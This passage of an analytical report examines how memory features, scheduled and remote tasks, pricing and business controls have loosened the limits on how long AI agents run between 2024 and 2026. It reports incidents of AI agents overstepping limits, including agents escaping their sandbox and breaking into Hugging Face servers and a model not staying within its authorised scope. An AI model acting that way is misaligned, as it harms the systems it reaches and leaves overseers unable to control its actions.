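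These tools reduce the work lost to a time limit, but they also make the limit easier to get around. An agent that loses all its work after eight hours can't finish a 20-hour task, but one that saves its progress can continue for as long as something keeps restarting it. If a scheduler loads the latest checkpoint every morning, the eight-hour limit only divides one long run into pieces. How long the agent can operate then depends on whether the scheduler needs anyone's permission to restart it.

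Easier restarts may also change what people ask agents to do. A company that can resume a month-long project after each time limit has more reason to start one, and more to lose if it refuses to renew the agent halfway through.

A saved checkpoint can let an agent restart after its mandate has ended. Suppose the company ends the watcher's mandate on Friday but keeps its last checkpoint on a server. In March, an employee who needs a similar tool could load it, and the agent would resume with its old instructions and outdated information about the software. Rechecking its permissions would limit what it could do, but the employee might grant new ones. If the company wants the agent to stop for good on Friday, it should delete the checkpoint or require a fresh mandate before anyone can load it. It should keep the log it needs for later investigations in a form that can't restart the agent.

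## Commercial and user pressure for agents that keep running

Since early 2024, companies that sell AI assistants have removed many of the points at which their products stopped or forgot. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, distinguishes long-running execution, where a program works for hours or days, from persistent agency, where an agent keeps an identity and memories across tasks. Ding and colleagues call an agent always-on if what it stored earlier affects what it does now, even if it seldom runs. By that definition, ChatGPT became always-on when it gained memory in 2024, more than two years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which can work on one project for hours.

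### Memory from one chat to the next

On 13 February 2024, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* announced a test in which ChatGPT could save facts about a user and recall them in later chats. It saved details both on request and unprompted. By September, the feature had reached free, Plus, Team and Enterprise accounts. ChatGPT still carried over only the saved facts, and users could switch memory off or open a Temporary Chat, which neither reads the memory nor adds to it.

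On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past conversations. VentureBeat described this as the new default, although people who had already opted out of memory stayed out. Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* (2025) reported that Plus and Pro subscribers got it first, except in places including the UK and the European Economic Area. Free users received a lighter version in June. OpenAI says this version gives "short term continuity", while the paid version provides a longer-term understanding of the user, so longer memory had become something people paid for.

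Anthropic started more cautiously. In August 2025, Claude looked up past chats only when a user asked. A month later, it began remembering automatically for Team and Enterprise customers, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025) reported. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* called the feature "fully optional", and VentureBeat contrasted it with ChatGPT and Gemini, which stored past conversations without being asked.

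By August 2026, the default for consumers had reversed. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced a single memory for ordinary chats and for Cowork, its agent for office tasks, on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans. For Team and Enterprise customers, administrators decide whether memory is available, and each user has to turn it on. Claude also began saving topics during a conversation instead of afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that this removes the pause at the end, when a user might have decided the exchange wasn't worth keeping.

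Google removed a different limit in January 2026, when its Personal Intelligence feature let Gemini search a person's Gmail, photos, and search and YouTube history. The assistant could then use information the person had never given it directly. According to TechRepublic's *Daily Tech Insider Unpacks AI Assistants' Leap From Code to Chores*, users had to opt in and could control each app separately.

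### Work that starts and continues by itself

ChatGPT gained scheduled tasks in early 2025, so a user no longer had to be present to start each run. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI launches Scheduled Tasks in ChatGPT* lists a limit of ten active tasks at the time. Longer jobs were still difficult. Automated tasks in OpenAI's Atlas browser tended to stop after a few minutes when Ars Technica's staff tried them in 2025, according to its article *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026).

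In spring 2026, more of this work moved off the user's own computer. A local scheduled task in the Claude desktop app starts a new session for each run, and it runs only while the app is open and the computer is awake. If the computer sleeps for six days, the app makes up one missed daily run and drops the rest. On 14 April, Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) announced routines, which run such work on Anthropic's machines and can start on a schedule, on a signal from other software or after a change in a code repository. These remote tasks are exempt from Claude Code's seven-day expiry.

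OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced agents that a whole team can share. They run on OpenAI's computers, keep a memory, follow a schedule and answer requests in Slack. Whoever sets up an agent can choose whether it must ask before it sends an email or edits a spreadsheet. Administrators can suspend any agent.

In May, Google announced Gemini Spark, which its *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (2026) describes as a personal agent that works around the clock, even with the user's laptop closed and phone locked. It runs on dedicated machines in Google's cloud. The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026) reported that AI Ultra subscribers would get it first. On 9 July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, which can also run scheduled tasks while its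 user is away.

Meta arrived later and focused on home life, an emphasis that Fortune (2026) contrasted in August with the office agents of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Fortune also quoted an analyst who thought claims about social media harming children would make it harder for Meta to build credibility.

Open-source agents had fewer limits from the start. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's inbox, has a heartbeat, a timer that wakes it to check whether anything needs attention. In April 2026, its documentation gave the default interval as 30 minutes, or an hour for people who connected it through an Anthropic login. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a rival agent called Hermes allows one heartbeat per session and any number of scheduled jobs, which survive a restart.

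The commercial products still limit how much an agent can run unprompted. The ChatGPT figures below come from OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a help page, and the Claude Code figures from its April announcement:

| Product | Limit on automatic runs | Way to get more |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, tasks on a schedule | 3 active tasks on Free and Go, 5 on Plus, 10 on Business and Edu, 15 on Pro and Enterprise; at most daily on Free and hourly on eligible paid plans | A higher plan |
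| ChatGPT, tasks that respond to events | 30 runs an hour and 720 a day across all such tasks | None stated |
| Claude Code routines | 5 runs a day on Pro, 15 on Max, 25 on Team and Enterprise | Paying for extra usage |
| Hermes scheduled jobs | No limit on the number of jobs | Not needed |

A ChatGPT Plus subscriber with five hourly tasks can have 120 runs a day, while a Claude Pro subscriber gets five routines before paying extra. These allowances aren't directly comparable, because a routine may spend an hour repairing software while a ChatGPT task may only check for a parcel.

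### Stored memory and the cost of leaving

The more an assistant knows about its user, the more the user has to explain again after switching to a competitor. The Next Web argues that the context a system holds is what makes switching hard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the same idea as a benefit when he wrote in April 2025 of "ai systems that get to know you over your life". Deleting every memory after three months would limit how much customers could lose by leaving, so a company has a commercial reason to keep memories longer.

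Memory can also help a challenger win users. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic was giving free users memory while it tried to keep a sudden influx of new customers. ChatGPT already offered memory on its free plan. Anthropic also made it easier to bring memories over from other chatbots. Its import tool was a prompt that users pasted into their old chatbot, and they then copied the answer into Claude, according to 9to5Mac's *Free Claude users can now use memory and import context from rivals*. Anthropic promised that users could export their memories from Claude at any time.

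Memories can't be much of a barrier to switching products if a user can copy and paste months of them, but other parts of a long-running agent are harder to move. When one ChatGPT user shares a scheduled task with another, the link includes the instructions and schedule but not saved memories, earlier results, attached files or app credentials. Someone moving the release watcher to another company's product would probably have to reconnect the code server, approve its permissions and let the new agent learn the recurring faults again. Switching takes more work the longer an agent runs, whether or not its maker intended that to keep customers.

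### Charging by the month or by the hour

How a company charges affects whether it wants its agents to stop. Suppose a customer's agent runs for h hours a month and each hour costs the company c. With a flat monthly fee F, the company earns

F − c·h

so every extra hour loses money. If it charges a price m for each hour instead, it earns

(m − c)·h

and every extra hour makes money, provided that m is higher than c.

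Anthropic ran into the first case in April 2026, when people were using their Claude subscriptions to power OpenClaw and similar tools. The Next Web (2026) estimated that one such agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's developer prices. The Max subscription cost $200 a month, so one day could use up five to 25 months of fees. The comparison overstates Anthropic's loss if its developer prices include a profit, but the gap is very large.

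The Decoder (2026) reported that Claude subscriptions no longer covered outside tools from 5 April. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that Anthropic had to manage its capacity and that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". People could still run Claude in OpenClaw by paying for what they used. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) described a wider conflict between enthusiasts who want agents that run constantly and developers trying to control costs.

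This change tightened a limit for subscribers and weakened Anthropic's reason for having one, since a customer who pays by use can run an agent all month without costing the company money. Nine days later, Anthropic launched its own routines, which do count against a subscription and have a daily limit. Limited capacity explains both decisions. The outcome also suits a company that would rather people ran persistent agents in its own products, though the timing alone doesn't show this was the motive.

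OpenAI has also moved toward charging by usage. Its workspace agents were free until 6 May 2026 and then cost credits, and ChatGPT Work uses more of a customer's allowance for more complex work. OpenAI said in July that more than five million people used Codex, its coding agent, every week, and that over a million of them used it for work outside software development. These company figures don't measure how long people use the agent.

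### Benchmarks, rivals and impatient users

Long tasks also bring prestige, but that is a weak explanation for why a product would lose its time limit, and the companies don't give it as a reason in their announcements. Osmani's account of long-running agents treats the time horizon, the measure Kwa and colleagues introduced, as the headline evidence of progress. METR, the research organisation that publishes it, doubled the number of tasks longer than eight hours in an early 2026 update. A model that stops early on those tasks will score worse than one that carries on. But task length is based on how long a person would take, so the benchmark rewards ability on long tasks more than long unattended runs.

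Competition is a stronger pressure. OpenAI presented ChatGPT Work as able to stay with a project for hours, which answered the complaint Ars Technica had made about its earlier agent. Siegler, a technology writer, credits OpenClaw's sudden popularity with returning the industry's attention to personal assistants. Users who dislike ChatGPT's limit of 15 tasks can also install Hermes, an open-source agent that has no such limit. Still, most people don't install their own agents, and ChatGPT's limits remain.

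Users press for fewer stops too. Most Claude Code users had at some point turned off some of its approval prompts, and the program's limit on repeating tasks grew from three days to seven in 2026. A user in the Czech Republic wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), that they would have paid for Plus to get the new memory if OpenAI had offered it there. A user who already trusts an agent finds each stop a burden and usually doesn't see the benefit, because nothing went wrong.

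### Bills from forgotten tasks

A forgotten task can still cost money. If a heartbeat costs five cents each time it wakes an agent, running it every 30 minutes for 30 days costs $72 for 1,440 checks, even if the agent never finds anything to do. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can likewise use up a customer's allowance without posting any update, and OpenAI advises people to pause those they no longer need.

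Some limits have tightened, possibly because of cost. By June 2026, ChatGPT's original maximum of ten active tasks had fallen to five for Plus users, though it had risen by five for Pro users. IT Brief New Zealand also reported that month that tasks could run at most once an hour and that unattended ones might pause after a period of inactivity. In later OpenClaw documentation, the heartbeat has become an ordinary scheduled job that a user can permanently delete, and each additional agent needs its own job. According to OpenClaw's *Automation and tasks*, a one-time job deletes itself after it succeeds.

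Other changes, by contrast, let ChatGPT run more often. The hourly limit on its tasks now has an exception for tasks that respond to events, such as a new email. These tasks can run up to 30 times an hour. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may also create a weekly update that the user never requested. The user can pause or delete it, but forgotten recurring tasks are harder to prevent when the product starts them.

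### Security incidents and the pauses of 2026

An agent that remembers months of someone's work and can act on their computer gives an attacker more to steal. The Next Web made this point when Anthropic joined Claude's two memories. It noted that researchers had found in July that Cowork could read credentials on a Mac after escaping its virtual machine. Also in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, cites this as a case where blame is easy to assign, because OpenAI both made and used the agents.

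OpenAI then took a two-week pause from the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

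These decisions are expensive for a company competing for customers, so they are evidence that commercial pressure does not always win. But they delayed new models without shortening the runs of agents already on sale, and ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks remained available afterwards. When OpenAI paused staff access to its long-running model, it restored access with a monitor and other safeguards but did not shorten the model's runs. If only one developer pauses, customers can still use another's agents, so the pause may have little effect on how long agents run in practice unless several developers pause together.

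### What organisations demand

Business customers have obtained the clearest limits. Administrators on the ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans must enable tasks that respond to events before anyone can use them. These tasks are off by default on the Healthcare plan, and OpenAI tells those customers not to use them for protected health information. Administrators on the Enterprise and Edu plans can also cap spending on ChatGPT Work for the whole organisation, a group or one person.

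European privacy law adds to this pressure. European companies have to document what personal data their tools retain, The Next Web notes, so a memory that fills automatically creates work for them. The law may also explain why ChatGPT's fuller memory reached Europe late, although Neowin's report doesn't give a reason. Some of Claude's limits apply to everyone. By default it doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics, and it never stores criminal history or immigration status, even if a user has turned on sensitive topics.

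Liability should push in the same direction, because a company that can lose a lawsuit has reason to know which of its agents are still running. That pressure disappears when nobody can be held responsible. Pearson describes agents whose owner has died or disappeared, agents that belong to a shell company with no money, and chains of sub-agents too long to trace. As a thought experiment, not a recommendation, she considers requiring such agents to hold assets that a court could seize. This would deter an agent only if the agent kept one identity, valued money and expected to be around when the penalty came. The remedy would therefore need agents to persist, which a lapsing mandate prevents. An end date is a simpler way to handle an agent whose owner has died, provided the agent can't renew its own mandate.

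### People who refuse or delete memory

The announcements from OpenAI and Anthropic explain how to switch memory off but don't include figures on how many people do. Public comments from users are mixed. In April 2025, VentureBeat reported unease about how much ChatGPT would know. On OpenAI's forum, one person called memory's reach its great downside but conceded that a sizeable group got real value from it, and another wanted a simple button beside each chat to exclude it from memory. Forum posters aren't typical users, so these comments show the range of opinion but little about how common each view is.

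Anthropic could measure how much memory use reflects users' preferences rather than the default setting. It turns memory on by default for consumers and off by default for business users. If few people in either group changed the setting, the default would determine whether most of them use memory. The groups differ in other ways, so a fairer test would randomly assign the default among new consumers.

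A user who wants ChatGPT to forget a conversation may have to delete the conversation, the memories saved from it and a scheduled task. Deleting the conversation only pauses the task, and the user can resume it later. If the user shared the task, deleting the link doesn't remove copies that other people have already made. Claude now lists its memories as short files that a user can read, correct or delete one at a time, which makes it easier for users who look for these files to reject what Claude has remembered.

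### Where the limits went

In organisations, administrators now set many of the limits on agents. That keeps a person in charge, but one decision may cover thousands of agents and years of use, much like a standing approval. For example, an administrator who enables event-triggered tasks in May hasn't considered the specific task an employee sets up in October.

Users can now pay to exceed some other limits. Claude Code's daily maximum for routines stops an agent only until its user pays for extra usage, so it filters out tasks that aren't worth the money. But a harmful task can be worth the money to whoever runs it, and a forgotten one keeps running if the payments are automatic.

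Automated monitoring has replaced some human approval. In ChatGPT Work, a model reviews important actions before they happen, and Claude Code's auto mode does something similar. These checks can catch a dangerous action within minutes of a run starting, which a weekly limit can't do, but they don't cover whether the job still needs doing.

Consumers have lost the most, because they have no administrator to change the defaults for them, the product accumulates memories about them unless they object, and it may even create tasks for them. The limits they still have are mainly ones that also save the company computing power, such as a cap on active tasks. ChatGPT's automatic pause for inactive tasks is the closest of these to a lapse, because it works even when everyone has forgotten the task. OpenAI says only that such tasks "may pause", not after how long, so a user who needs a task to end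 on Friday still has to set the date.
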